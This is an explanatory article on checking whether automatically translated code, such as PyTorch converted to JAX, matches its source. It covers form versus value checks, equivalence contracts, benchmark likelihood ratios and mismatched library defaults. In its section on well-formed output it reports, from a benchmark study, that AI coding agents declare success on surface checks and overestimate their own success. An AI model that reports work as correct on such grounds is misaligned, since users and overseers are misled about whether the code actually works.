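# Automated code translation: when the output has the right form and the wrong values

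## What it means for translated code to match its source

Automated code translation uses software to rewrite a working program in another form while keeping its behaviour. The new program may use another programming language, such as Rust instead of C, or another framework (a library that supplies a program's main building blocks). It may also target another hardware platform, such as a graphics chip from a different maker. The original program is the *source*, and the translated program under test is the *candidate*.

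For decades programmers translated code by hand or with converters that apply fixed rewriting rules. AI coding agents, which are language models that read a project's files, edit them, run commands and act on the results, now do much of this work. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Converted, Not Equivalent*, point to large-scale industrial use, including code migration at Google, and their measurements suggest why. They had agents convert whole training programs from PyTorch to JAX, two widely used libraries for building neural networks. A human expert needed 4.4 hours on average for one conversion, while an agent's attempt took 0.26 hours, or about sixteen minutes. When an attempt takes so little time, most of the difficulty lies in finding out whether the result is right.

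Both libraries compute with *tensors*. A tensor is an array of numbers with a fixed *shape*, the list of its dimensions, and a fixed *dtype*, the format used to store each number. A table of three rows and four columns has the shape (3, 4), and a single number has the empty shape. The dtype float32 stores each number in 32 bits, enough for about seven significant decimal digits. Floating-point formats can also represent infinity and NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as zero divided by zero. A tensor is *finite* if it contains neither.

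### One function, two defaults

The standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, the mean is 2.5, the distances from it are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the squares of those distances add up to 5. By default, PyTorch's *torch.std* divides this sum by *n* − 1, where *n* is how many numbers there are, and takes the square root, which gives √(5/3) = 1.291. The corresponding function in JAX divides by *n* by default, as NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, does, and returns √(5/4) = 1.118.

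Both libraries are correct. Dividing by *n* gives the spread of these four numbers. Dividing by *n* − 1, which statisticians call Bessel's correction, estimates the spread of a population from a sample. So 1.118 is a valid standard deviation, and it is wrong only as a translation, because the source returns 1.291. A reader can't detect the error from the number 1.118 alone.

This mistake is easy to make because the obvious translation of a function is the function with the same name. The documentation of one open-source converter lists the PyTorch and JAX functions as a "Direct Mapping" in its entry *Std*. Such a mapping preserves the values only if the converter also specifies the divisor in the new call. With the argument `correction=1`, JAX uses the same divisor as PyTorch.

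Suppose a programmer makes the slip. The candidate still runs and, like the source, returns one finite number with an empty shape and the same dtype. It therefore passes every *form check*, which is a check of compilation, type, shape, dtype, required fields or finiteness that never compares values with the source. A *value check* runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results. On 1, 2, 3, 4, the results differ by 0.173, or 13 percent of the source's value. *Sage* (2026) notes that a draft translation of mathematics into a formal proof language can likewise lose a critical hypothesis and still type-check.

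A value check is only as good as its inputs, however. The same two functions give these results on other data:

| Input | PyTorch default | JAX default | Gap, relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.291 | 1.118 | 13.4% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| the whole numbers 1 to 100 | 29.01 | 28.87 | 0.5% |
| 7 alone | NaN | 0 | no comparison possible |

Four equal numbers have a standard deviation of 0 whatever the divisor, so a value check on them passes despite the error. With a hundred numbers, the divisors are 99 and 100, and the results are nearly equal. With a single number, *n* − 1 is zero, so PyTorch divides zero by zero and returns NaN. A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Std of single element tensor is nan* had expected 0, which is what dividing by *n* gives. A finiteness check would expose this difference only if someone also ran it on the PyTorch source, because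 the JAX candidate returns 0 and passes. If the translation had gone from JAX to PyTorch, the check would have caught the NaN in the candidate.

### Observational equivalence

Before comparing two programs, one has to state the *contract*, the list of behaviours in which the candidate must agree with the source. Two programs are *observationally equivalent* if they agree on everything an outside user can observe, even if their internals differ completely. For example, the candidate may store its data differently, or do in one step what takes the source ten. In practice, a claim of equivalence always refers to a stated set of inputs and a stated *tolerance*, the largest numerical difference that still counts as agreement.

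Song and colleagues turn this into a formula. Their contract has five parts, which the evaluator fixes before looking at any candidate:

- Γ, an admission test that determines whether a program can enter the comparison at all;
- *X*, a set of probes, each of them one bounded interaction with the program, such as building a batch of training data, running the model once or repeating a few training steps;
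- *O*, the artifacts that the program must expose in response (an *artifact* is anything a program produces that someone can inspect, such as a file, a tensor or a loss value);
- Δ, a measure of disagreement between two artifacts;
- ε, the tolerance.

Write *P* for the source, *Q* for the candidate, and *S*<sub>P</sub>(*x*) for the artifacts that *P* exposes on probe *x*. In slightly simplified notation, the candidate passes exactly when

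$$\Gamma(P)=1,\quad \Gamma(Q)=1,\quad \text{and}\quad \Delta\big(S_P(x),\,S_Q(x)\big)\preceq\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } x\in X.$$

If a program crashes on a probe, never finishes, omits an artifact or returns a NaN, *S* takes the value ⊥, and any comparison with ⊥ counts as an infinite disagreement. The last row of the table would therefore fail outright.

Γ is a form check, and it comes first because a table of twelve numbers can't be subtracted from a list of five. Passing it makes a comparison possible, but only the condition on Δ provides evidence that the candidate computes the same thing as the source.

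The set *O* must also contain enough information to tell different computations apart. In machine learning, the *loss*, a single number that measures how far a model's predictions are from the desired ones, is not enough by itself. Song and colleagues warn that two programs can produce nearly identical losses on one batch of data and still differ sharply in their *gradients*, the quantities that determine how training changes the model. This is possible because the loss combines many numbers into one, so different computations can produce the same value. Their contract therefore also requires the gradients, the losses over several further training steps, and other tensors that depend on the training method.

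We must also choose Δ and ε. Requiring exact equality would be too strict because floating-point arithmetic rounds after every operation, so two correct programs that add the terms of a long sum in different orders can differ in the last digits. For programs that use the 16-bit format fp16, Song and colleagues set both the absolute and the relative tolerance at 0.02. They also require a cosine similarity of at least 0.995. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitude.

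The standard deviation shows how differently these measures behave. Dividing by *n* instead of *n* − 1 multiplies every result by √((*n* − 1)/*n*). If a program computes many standard deviations, each over *n* numbers, the candidate's list of results is a constant multiple of the source's, so the cosine similarity is exactly 1. The relative error is 13 percent for four numbers but drops below 2 percent once *n* reaches 26. For the whole numbers from 1 to 100, the candidate passes with a relative tolerance of 0.02 but fails with an absolute tolerance of 0.02, since the results differ by 0.145.

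In a later version of the benchmark Song and colleagues concede that any fixed tolerance is arbitrary, and they replace the cutoffs with a continuous score. For two single numbers *a* and *b* it is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$1-\frac{2\,|a-b|}{|a|+|b|}.$$

When the model runs once, rounding noise alone lowers a correct translation's score to about 0.999. The pair 1.291 and 1.118 scores 0.856, and even the pair from the hundred numbers scores 0.995, visibly below the score for a correct translation. This is an improvement, but anyone deciding whether to ship the candidate still needs a threshold that separates noise from error, and the score does not provide one.

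An *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is correct. Oracles are hard to find in many kinds of software testing, but translation has an unusually good one in the running source program. Song and colleagues derive their contract from that program rather than from a written description of the task. They first check that the source runs, exposes every required artifact and gives the same results each time under a fixed random seed. The last check is needed because a translation would have no fixed values to match if the source's output changed from run to run.

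A source program can contain errors. If its author should have divided by *n* but used PyTorch's default by oversight, a faithful candidate reproduces the error, and one that corrects it fails the value check. Two programs can therefore be equivalent without either doing what its users need. Whoever writes the contract decides what counts as observable, which can include speed. The later version of the benchmark gives no credit on its full training and serving runs to a candidate that exceeds a time limit derived from the source, even when all the candidate's numbers agree.

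### Why every contract is bounded

No tool can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always agree. Such a tool would make the choice of probes unnecessary, but it could also be used to tell whether any program *A* finishes on any input *i*. Given *A* and *i*, one could write a program *T* that runs *A* on *i*, discards the result, and then does what the source does. If *A* finishes, *T* returns what the source returns. If *A* runs forever, *T* never returns anything, so it is not equivalent to any source that does. Using the tool to compare *T* with such a source would therefore show whether *A* finishes on *i*, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every *A* and *i*.

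Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, considered programs that list sets of whole numbers. Rice's theorem states that if some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can determine, from the program alone, whether the set it lists has that property. Containing the same numbers as the set listed by a given source program is such a property. Rice showed that the theorem also holds when only programs that always return a value are admitted. He also remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions, so a proof of equivalence for one given pair of programs remains possible.

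The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. On a real machine, a function of four float32 numbers has finitely many inputs, so in principle one could test them all. But even if the function fits on one line, there are 2<sup>128</sup> combinations, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and testing them at a billion comparisons per second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years.

Practical tests therefore check only a sample of cases. A single probe refutes equivalence if the results differ by more than rounding can explain. When all the probes agree within that tolerance, they establish agreement only on those probes, and how far the conclusion extends beyond them depends on how they were chosen. Song and colleagues acknowledge this limit by calling their equivalence "finite", because a fixed set of bounded tests decides it, and "external", because the tests cover only what a user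 could observe through the program's training interface.

### Well-formed output as evidence

Many translations are not held to even a bounded contract. Song and colleagues write that coding agents often "declare success on artifacts that satisfy surface checks" but break the semantic contract that users care about. A program's *semantics* are what it computes, as opposed to how its text or output is laid out. Such an agent checks that the program has an entry point it can call, that the loss is finite and that a file has appeared on disk, and it treats these signs of a well-formed result as evidence that the conversion is correct.

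One case comes from a program that trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using one loss for the model's ordinary predictions and another for the preferences. On the test input, the source gave an ordinary loss of 12.49. The candidate gave 0.245 because it had put the preference loss in that field. Both values are single finite numbers, and the wrong one looks better because training aims to make losses small. In the first round of experiments, the best system met the full contract on fewer than three in ten tasks at its first attempt, and every system overestimated its own success.

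## How much a passed type, shape or finiteness check proves

A finite loss with the right shape is some evidence that a translation works, because a broken translation might have crashed or returned NaN. The evidence is weaker the more often wrong translations also return finite losses with the right shape.

A form check examines only a summary of the output, such as its type, its shape or whether it is finite. If the source program and its translation produce outputs with the same summary for every input, no check that uses only that summary can tell the programs apart, however many inputs someone tries. For example, the two standard deviations 1.291 and 1.118 are both finite floating-point scalars, so they pass the same type, shape and finiteness checks.

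A finiteness check on a float32 number rules out only one in 256 possible bit patterns. Of the 2<sup>32</sup> patterns, 2<sup>24</sup> are infinities or NaNs, and the check accepts all the others, about 4.28 billion.

A similar count can be made for whole programs that take one byte and return one byte. A byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, so such a program assigns one of 256 outputs to each of 256 inputs. There are 256<sup>256</sup> such functions, about 3 × 10<sup>616</sup>, and a type check rules out none of them because they all have the same type. Comparing one output with the source program's output for the same input rules out 255 in every 256, and each further input checked divides the number left by 256 again.

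Real translation errors are not spread evenly across these functions. A wrong candidate is usually a near copy of the source with a small mistake in it. Suppose the source adds one to a byte but stays at 255, while the candidate wraps from 255 to 0. They agree on 255 of the 256 inputs, so ten random inputs will expose the error less than 4 percent of the time. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) state the corresponding assumption that agreement on a finite set of test data establishes correctness only if the program is "not pathological".

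The unevenness can also make form checks more effective, because many real mistakes cause a crash or a missing field. To find out how these effects balance, we need to count translations that somebody actually produced rather than possible functions.

### A passed check as evidence

Let *M* mean that a candidate matches its source, and *F* that it passes the form check. The odds of *M* are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a pass:

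$$\frac{P(M\mid F)}{P(\text{not }M\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid M)}{P(F\mid \text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds. A candidate that matches the source also has the source's types and shapes, so *P*(*F* | *M*) is 1. The ratio is therefore 1 divided by the share of wrong candidates that pass.

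The counts come from Song and colleagues' benchmark of 45 conversions from PyTorch to JAX. Its first stage checks form. The evaluator builds the candidate and compares its parameter names and shapes with the source's, along with the fields, shapes and dtypes of the first batch of data. Later stages compare values.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.7, produced 45 candidates, of which 41 passed the form stage and 12 passed everything. Of the 33 wrong candidates, 29 had the right form, so the likelihood ratio is 33/29, or 1.14, and a pass raises the chance of a match from 26.7 percent (12 in 45) to 29.3 percent (12 in 41). GLM 5, a Chinese open-weight model, also produced 45 candidates, of which 22 passed the form stage and 3 passed everything. Only 19 of its 42 wrong candidates had the right form, so its ratio is 2.2, and a pass doubles the chance of a match, from 6.7 to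 13.6 percent.

The same calculation for every system with at least one full pass, at its first attempt, gives:

| System | Passed form stage | Passed everything | Wrong candidates that passed form stage | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5 | 22 | 3 | 19 of 42 | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 | 10 | 18 of 35 | 1.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 | 5 | 27 of 40 | 1.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 6 | 27 of 39 | 1.44 |
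| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 36 | 10 | 26 of 35 | 1.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38 | 13 | 25 of 32 | 1.28 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 41 | 12 | 29 of 33 | 1.14 |

The ratio falls steadily as the systems get better at producing the right form. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because a check that every candidate passes can't separate good candidates from bad ones. In practice, a reviewer who learned to trust well-formed output from a weak translator will give it too much weight when it comes from a strong one. The ratio also falls when one system gets more tries. With up to three attempts per task, GLM 5 passed the form stage on 35 tasks and every stage on 5, and its ratio dropped to 1.33.

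A candidate that fails the form check still cannot go on to pass, and the check takes little compute, which is a good reason to run it first. For comparison, 18 of Claude Code's candidates passed the next stage, which compares outputs, losses and gradients with the source's. Six of those failed later, so the likelihood ratio for passing that stage is 33/6, or 5.5, and the chance of a full pass rises to two in three.

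These are small numbers from one benchmark. If we treat the tasks as independent, sampling error alone gives a range of about 1.05 to 1.4 for Claude Code's ratio and about 1.7 to 3.2 for GLM 5's. Rate limits kept five of Sonnet 4.6's attempts from finishing, and leaving them out lowers its ratio to 1.67. We also use the benchmark's verdict as a proxy for equivalence, although it depends on the chosen probes and tolerances.

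### Types at function boundaries

Type checks seem more useful for locating errors. *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models* (Zhang, David and colleagues, 2025) describes Oxidizer, a tool that researchers at Amazon and the University of Bristol built to translate Go projects into Rust. It splits a project into functions and type definitions and has a language model translate them one at a time, starting with those the others depend on.

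Before translating anything, Oxidizer runs the Go project's own tests and records the inputs and outputs of each function. To check a translated type, it writes a recorded Go value as JSON, reads that as the Rust type, and then converts it back to Go the same way. If the value doesn't come back intact, the types are incompatible, and the model has to try again.

One example comes from code that validates banking transactions. In Go, a list can be *nil*, meaning there is no list, and the source function tested for this. The model chose a Rust list type that can't be nil. When it later translated the function, it couldn't write the nil test, so it tested whether every number in the list was nonzero. Both versions return true or false, but they give different results on ordinary data. If the function is looking for the number 5 in the list 0, 5, and the length is as expected, the source returns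 true and the candidate returns false. The compatibility check catches the bad type as soon as the model writes it, before any function uses it. Without the check, the error appears later, in different code, and the model may try to repair the wrong code.

Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit on eight open-source projects with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. On average, 73 percent of the translated functions reproduced the recorded outputs with the check on, and 62 percent with it off. The share rose in six of the projects, with the largest gain, from 29 to 71 percent, in a small library that splits personal names into parts. The improvement did not show up in compilation rates, because 98 percent of functions compiled either way.

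The same averages give a likelihood ratio for compilation of 27/25, or 1.08. All the functions that Zhang and colleagues validated compiled, and of the 27 percent they could not validate, 25 points compiled too. The true ratio is probably somewhat different, because they count a function with no recorded examples as a failure even if its translation is correct. We should still expect a ratio close to 1, because Oxidizer returns compiler errors to the model and asks for another version, up to a fixed limit. When a tool repairs its output until it passes a check, most of its wrong output passes too.

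The compatibility check also misses some errors. It caught a translation that had swapped a function's two arguments, a transaction record and a length, because a record can't be read as a number. It would have missed the swap if both arguments had been numbers. The check also depends on which values the tests contain. Go's ordinary integers can be negative, but a Rust type that can't hold negative numbers passes if no test uses one. Among the functions that still gave wrong results, Zhang and colleagues found calls to the wrong function and inappropriate operators, and neither error necessarily changes a type.

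### Crashes, and functions that do nothing

A crash, an endless loop or an unexpected NaN is usually a sign of a fault, even if you don't know the right answer. Software testers call such signs an *implicit oracle*. They take almost no effort to check, and many agents and test suites rely on them. In translation, they don't always indicate a fault, because the source may also crash or return NaN on the same input, as PyTorch's standard deviation does for a single number.

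How much an implicit oracle catches depends on what earlier checks have removed. The form stage in Song and colleagues' benchmark does not run the model, so some of Claude Code's 29 well-formed failures crashed later. Of 355 attempts by all eight systems, 48 had errors where JAX and PyTorch data met, 33 had data on the wrong device, and 25 used a number format that some part of the program did not support. Running the candidate exposes most of these errors.

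Other attempts ran but disagreed with the source's numbers: 41 in the outputs or loss of a single run, 32 in tensors specific to the training method, and 34 in the gradients. An attempt can be counted in more than one category, so between 41 and 107 attempts had at least one such disagreement. In one of them, the training loss had the opposite sign from the source's. A fuller form check that added a test run and a finiteness check would therefore do better than the 1.14 calculated above for Claude Code. We can't calculate how much better, because the published categories pool all the systems.

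With Oxidizer's compatibility checks on, every unit test that failed did so because the result was wrong, and none crashed. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a Java-to-Python project in which 24.7 percent of functions hit runtime errors during validation. The absence of crashes in Oxidizer's output was a real achievement, but a test that checked only for crashes would have flagged no functions and missed the remaining errors.

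Tests that check only for crashes can also miss functions that do nothing. A function is *pseudo-tested* if the test suite runs it but still passes after someone deletes its body or replaces it with a fixed return value. If the standard deviation function from the earlier example simply returned 0.0, the program would still run, and the result would be finite and have the right dtype and shape. A coverage report counts the lines that the tests execute, so it would show 100% coverage for this function.

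One simple way to find out how much a set of checks proves is to replace a function's body with a dummy return value of the right form and see whether any check fails. Mutation testing, which Budd and colleagues studied, makes smaller changes, such as replacing *n* − 1 with *n*, and counts how many the tests detect.

### When a few values settle the rest

Some types restrict a function much more tightly than "one byte in, one byte out". Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, considered *generic* functions, which must work in the same way for data of every type. Suppose *r* takes a list of elements of any type *X* and returns a list of elements of that type. Since *r* has no operations that it could perform on an unknown *X*, it can only rearrange, drop or repeat elements, without regard to what they are. For any function *a* that converts one element into another,

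$$a^*(r(L)) = r(a^*(L)),$$

where *L* is a list and *a*\* applies *a* to each element. Rearranging first and converting afterwards gives the same list as converting first. Wadler derives this from the type alone, and the general principle behind it is called *parametricity*.

A passed type check establishes what a function computes if the function takes one value of any type and returns a value of the same type. The theorem for this case is *a*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*a*(*x*)). If *a* turns every value into *c*, the left side is *c* and the right side is *f*(*c*), so *f* returns whatever it receives.

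For lists, the theorem reduces the number of values one has to compare. If *r* turns the list 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1, then by the theorem it must turn x, y, z into z, y, x, because any other list of three elements can be made by replacing 1, 2 and 3 with its own elements. One comparison per length is therefore enough, and ten comparisons cover every list of up to ten elements, whatever they contain. The comparisons are still necessary because a candidate that returns its list unchanged has the same type as one that reverses it.

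The argument fails when the type is specific. A function that removes odd numbers from a list of whole numbers can inspect its elements. Removing the odd numbers from 1, 2, 3 and then adding one gives 3, while adding one to each element first and then removing the odd numbers gives 2, 4. Wadler also shows that unrestricted recursion weakens the theorem and that a built-in equality test invalidates it. With such a test, a function could reverse lists whose elements all differ and return an empty list otherwise, and a comparison on 1, 2, 3 would not reveal this. Types constrain numerical code even less, because its functions take float32 tensors and can apply any arithmetic to them. The type of a standard deviation function, for example, doesn't specify the divisor.

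Arithmetic can itself make a few comparisons go a long way, provided that both programs compute polynomials, expressions built only from addition, subtraction and multiplication. The relevant result is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, whose history Lipton (2009), in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, recounts. Take a polynomial of degree *d* that is not zero everywhere, and choose a value for each variable at random from a finite set *S*. Then

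$$P(\text{the polynomial is zero at the chosen point})\le \frac{d}{|S|},$$

where |*S*| is the number of values in *S*. In one variable this is the familiar fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, and the proof extends it by adding one variable at a time. To compare two programs, apply the lemma to the difference between their polynomials. If the programs differ, they agree at a random point with probability at most *d*/|*S*|.

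The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is a polynomial of degree 2 once *n* is fixed. If a test draws four numbers independently from a million whole numbers and computes the variance with both divisors, the chance that the results agree is at most two in a million by the lemma. The actual chance is one in 10<sup>18</sup>, because the results agree only if all four numbers are equal. Even for polynomials of degree 100, the bound is one in ten thousand, and a second independent draw lowers it to one in a hundred million. Lipton, who found an early version of the lemma with Richard DeMillo while working on program testing, notes that a method without randomness could need as many as (*d* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup> evaluations for *n* variables.

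Programs that branch lose this protection, as the two byte functions that differ only at 255 show. Every byte function is a polynomial under a suitable exact arithmetic on 256 elements, but the difference between these two has degree 255. The lemma's upper bound on the probability that a random input misses the error is therefore 255/256, which is also the actual probability. A single *if* statement can have the same effect in a much larger program.

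Rounding causes a different problem, because comparisons must then allow some tolerance. The lemma guarantees only that the difference between two distinct polynomials is rarely zero, and a nonzero difference may well be smaller than the tolerance.

*Mirage* (2024) describes an optimiser that rewrites tensor programs to run faster and checks that each new version still computes the same thing. The optimiser avoids rounding in this comparison by running both versions on random whole numbers and keeping only the remainders after division by a prime number. The method also works for programs that contain division. It can handle exponentials by using a second prime, as long as no path through the program contains more than one exponential.

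The guarantee for these programs is weaker per test than for polynomials. If the formula for the difference has *k* terms, a wrong version may pass one test with a probability of about 1 − 1/*k*. With ten terms that is 90 percent, and reducing the risk to one in a million takes roughly 140 tests. The method applies to the exact formulas, not their rounded versions, so two programs can pass and still differ when one of them overflows in a 16-bit format. *Mirage* states that outside this restricted class, "random tests can hardly provide any correctness guarantees".

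*How well does graph superoptimization transfer?* (2026) describes a later optimiser for Huawei's Ascend chips that includes a random test of this general kind but uses a formal verifier by default, partly because computing the test results on an ordinary processor takes too long. Random tests also need tensors of a fixed shape, and two programs that agree at one shape may differ at another. *Prism* (2026) points out the need for fixed shapes when explaining why its optimiser applies algebraic rules instead.

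## How tensor code keeps its shape and changes its values

Many operations change a tensor's values but not its shape. Translating code from PyTorch to JAX involves plenty of them. These translations often use Flax, a library that adds ready-made neural-network layers to JAX.

### The same numbers in a different order

Suppose the source transposes a 2-by-3 matrix, which turns its rows into columns. The candidate instead reshapes it, which reads the numbers row by row and cuts them into rows of a new length:

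$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\4&5&6\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{transposed:}\ \begin{pmatrix}1&4\\2&5\\3&6\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{reshaped:}\ \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\\5&6\end{pmatrix}$$

Both results have the shape (3, 2), the same dtype and only finite values. They also have the same sum, mean and maximum because they contain the same six numbers. Comparing them element by element shows that they differ in four of the six positions, unless all the numbers in the test input are identical.

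Copied weights can go wrong in the same way. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights. PyTorch stores the weights for each output in a row of this matrix and Flax stores them in a column, so Flax's migration guide for PyTorch users transposes each matrix when copying it. If a programmer forgets to transpose a 1000-by-2048 matrix, the shapes don't match and the copy fails. A square matrix has the same shape either way, so the copy succeeds. For example, if the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the input is (1, 1), PyTorch returns (3, 7), but a Flax layer with the untransposed matrix returns (4, 6).

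The guide's loading code compares only shapes before it accepts a weight, so it would let this error pass. The guide then runs both models on the same random images and checks that their outputs match within a relative tolerance of 0.00001, which would catch the error.

Transposing every weight matrix is not a safe rule either. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares Hugging Face's Transformers, a library of reference models, with vLLM, an engine that runs the same models faster. Both use PyTorch, yet they store GPT-2's linear weights in opposite orders. The Transformers version already has Flax's order. If a converter transposed those weights anyway, the square matrices, which are common in language models, would keep their shape, and their values would end up in the wrong positions without any error message.

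PyTorch and Flax also store image batches in different orders: PyTorch uses NCHW (image number, channel, height, width), and Flax uses NHWC. A mix-up usually shows in the shapes until the network flattens each image's values into one list. In one of the guide's examples, a layer produces four channels of 5 by 5 values, which become a list of 100 in either order. PyTorch lists all 25 values of one channel before starting the next, while Flax lists all four channels' values for one pixel before moving to the next pixel. Only 4 of the 100 values have the same position in both lists, so a linear layer with weights copied from the source multiplies the other 96 by the wrong weights. The candidate has to transpose back to PyTorch's order before it flattens.

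Some tests can't reveal this error. If the network first averages each channel down to a single value, the two orders are the same. ResNet-50, the image classifier that the guide converts in full, does this, so a converter could pass on ResNet-50 and fail on a network that flattens whole images. Training a candidate from random weights would also miss the error, because the candidate would learn equally well with either order and its loss curve would look normal. The error shows up only when someone loads the source's trained weights.

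Many language models encode a token's position with *rotary embeddings*, which split a vector into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the position. GPT-J, an open model from 2021, pairs neighbouring numbers, whereas many other models pair each number in the first half of the vector with one in the second half. A rotation by 90 degrees turns a pair (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). Rotating every pair in the vector (1, 2, 3, 4) this way gives (−2, 1, −4, 3) if neighbours form the pairs and (−3, −4, 1, 2) if the halves do. Zhan and colleagues collected 13 known bugs from the issue trackers of vLLM and Transformers, including a wrong rotation scheme for GPT-J. A test with a single token at position zero would miss this bug, because the angle there is zero and both schemes leave the vector unchanged.

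### Subtracting a row from a column

When code subtracts one tensor from another of a different shape, PyTorch and JAX *broadcast* them. They line up the shapes from the right and repeat a tensor along any dimension that it lacks or in which its length is 1. This makes it easy to subtract one mean from a thousand numbers, but it can also pair numbers that don't belong together.

A model with one output per example typically returns predictions of shape (3, 1) for three examples, while the targets have the shape (3). Suppose the source flattens the predictions before it subtracts the targets, and the candidate leaves out that step. For predictions and targets that are both 1, 2, 3, the candidate computes

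$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&-2\\1&0&-1\\2&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The squares add up to 12, so their mean over nine entries is 1.33, while the source's mean squared error is 0. Both losses are single finite numbers, so both pass a form check. A form check on the model's output also passes, because the predictions are right.

Training makes the error harder to notice. For predictions *p*<sub>i</sub> and targets with mean *t̄*, the candidate's loss works out as

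$$\text{mean of }(p_i-\bar t)^2\;+\;\text{variance of the targets}.$$

The model can reduce only the first term, and it does so by moving every prediction towards the mean target. If it starts from the perfect predictions above, the loss falls from 1.33 to 0.67 as it learns to predict 2 for every input, so the loss curve looks like ordinary progress.

Running both loss functions on the same predictions and targets exposes the error if the batch has more than one example and the targets differ from one another. A test with a batch of one, or with dummy targets that are all zero, passes. According to JAX's *Configuration Options*, a programmer can also make this subtraction raise an error by changing the setting for automatic rank promotion, the step that adds a missing dimension. The setting would not help if the targets had the shape (1, 3), because then neither tensor lacks a dimension.

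### Defaults with the same name

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a list of numbers, then divides by the square root of the sum of their variance and a small constant, ε, which prevents division by zero. PyTorch's *LayerNorm* sets ε to 0.00001 by default. The default for the corresponding layer in Flax is 0.000001, according to its *Normalization* reference page.

The difference hardly matters for ordinary inputs. The pair −1, 1 has a variance of 1, and the two libraries' results differ by about five parts in a million. For the pair −0.001, 0.001, the variance is 0.000001, which equals Flax's ε and is a tenth of PyTorch's, so PyTorch returns ±0.302 and Flax returns ±0.707. A value check on random numbers of ordinary size would pass under most tolerances. Exposing the difference requires testing inputs that barely vary or comparing the layers' settings directly.

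GELU is a smooth function that many networks apply to each number between layers. By default, PyTorch's *GELU* computes *x*Φ(*x*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. JAX defaults to an approximation:

$$\frac{x}{2}\left(1+\tanh\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\big(x+0.044715\,x^3\big)\right)\right).$$

TensorFlow's documentation for *tf.nn.gelu* lists values for both the exact and approximate forms of the function. At *x* = 1 they are 0.84134 and 0.84119. At *x* = −3 they are −0.00405 and −0.00364, a relative difference of 10 percent. Both differences are within the absolute tolerance of 0.02 that Song and colleagues allow for 16-bit programs. Even so, Zhan and colleagues' collection of bugs also includes a mix-up of the two forms in Google's Gemma model, and vLLM's developers changed the code. In JAX, passing `approximate=False` selects the form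 that PyTorch uses by default.

With batch normalisation, the same argument has opposite meanings. During training, this layer rescales each feature with the mean and variance of the current batch. It also keeps running averages of both for later use, when the model may receive one example at a time. The *momentum* controls how fast these averages move. In PyTorch's *BatchNorm1d* it is the weight of the new value, with a default of 0.1, and in Flax it is the weight of the old average, with a default of 0.99. If the running mean is 0 and the next batch has a mean of 10, one update gives:

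| Layer | Calculation | New running mean |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, default momentum 0.1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 | 1.0 |
| Flax, with 0.1 copied from PyTorch | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 | 9.0 |
| Flax, default momentum 0.99 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 | 0.1 |
| Flax, momentum 0.9 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 | 1.0 |

Flax's migration guide gives the Flax default as 0.9, which would match PyTorch, but the reference page and the layer's source code (Flax, 2024) both give 0.99. A programmer or agent that trusts the guide and omits the argument gets running averages that move ten times too slowly. If every batch has a mean of 10, the running mean reaches 6.5 after ten updates in PyTorch and 0.96 in Flax.

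During training, the two models' outputs, losses and gradients agree whatever the momentum, because the layer uses the current batch's statistics. The error appears only when both models switch to evaluation mode after some training, or when a test compares their stored averages. The guide's comparison for this layer puts a new layer into evaluation mode before any update, so it would pass with any momentum.

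Even with the momentum corrected, the two layers store slightly different variances. As with the standard deviation, PyTorch divides by *n* − 1 when it updates the running variance and Flax divides by *n*. If the running variance is 1 and a feature has the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the next batch, PyTorch's new running variance is 1.067 and Flax's is 1.025. The gap shrinks as batches get larger. Since the Flax layer has no argument for the divisor, whoever writes the contract must either accept the gap or require a custom layer.

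### Precision and indices

Hardware can multiply numbers at a lower precision than the dtype the program stores them in. Google's AI chips, TPUs, are fastest with bfloat16, a format that has the range of float32 but keeps only two or three significant digits. According to a PyTorch precision tutorial, they were designed this way because researchers had found that neural networks could train at lower precision with no noticeable loss of accuracy. On these chips, JAX by default rounds float32 inputs to bfloat16 before a matrix multiplication and returns a float32 result.

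Rounding to bfloat16 can cause a large error when big terms cancel. In float32, the product of the row (1.003, 1) and the column (1000, −1000) is about 3. The nearest bfloat16 number to 1.003 is 1, so after rounding the product is 0. Both answers are finite float32 numbers, and a test on an ordinary processor would show no difference. Liang, Ingram and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning*, list precision among the defaults that disrupt numerical agreement, along with image layout and padding in attention layers.

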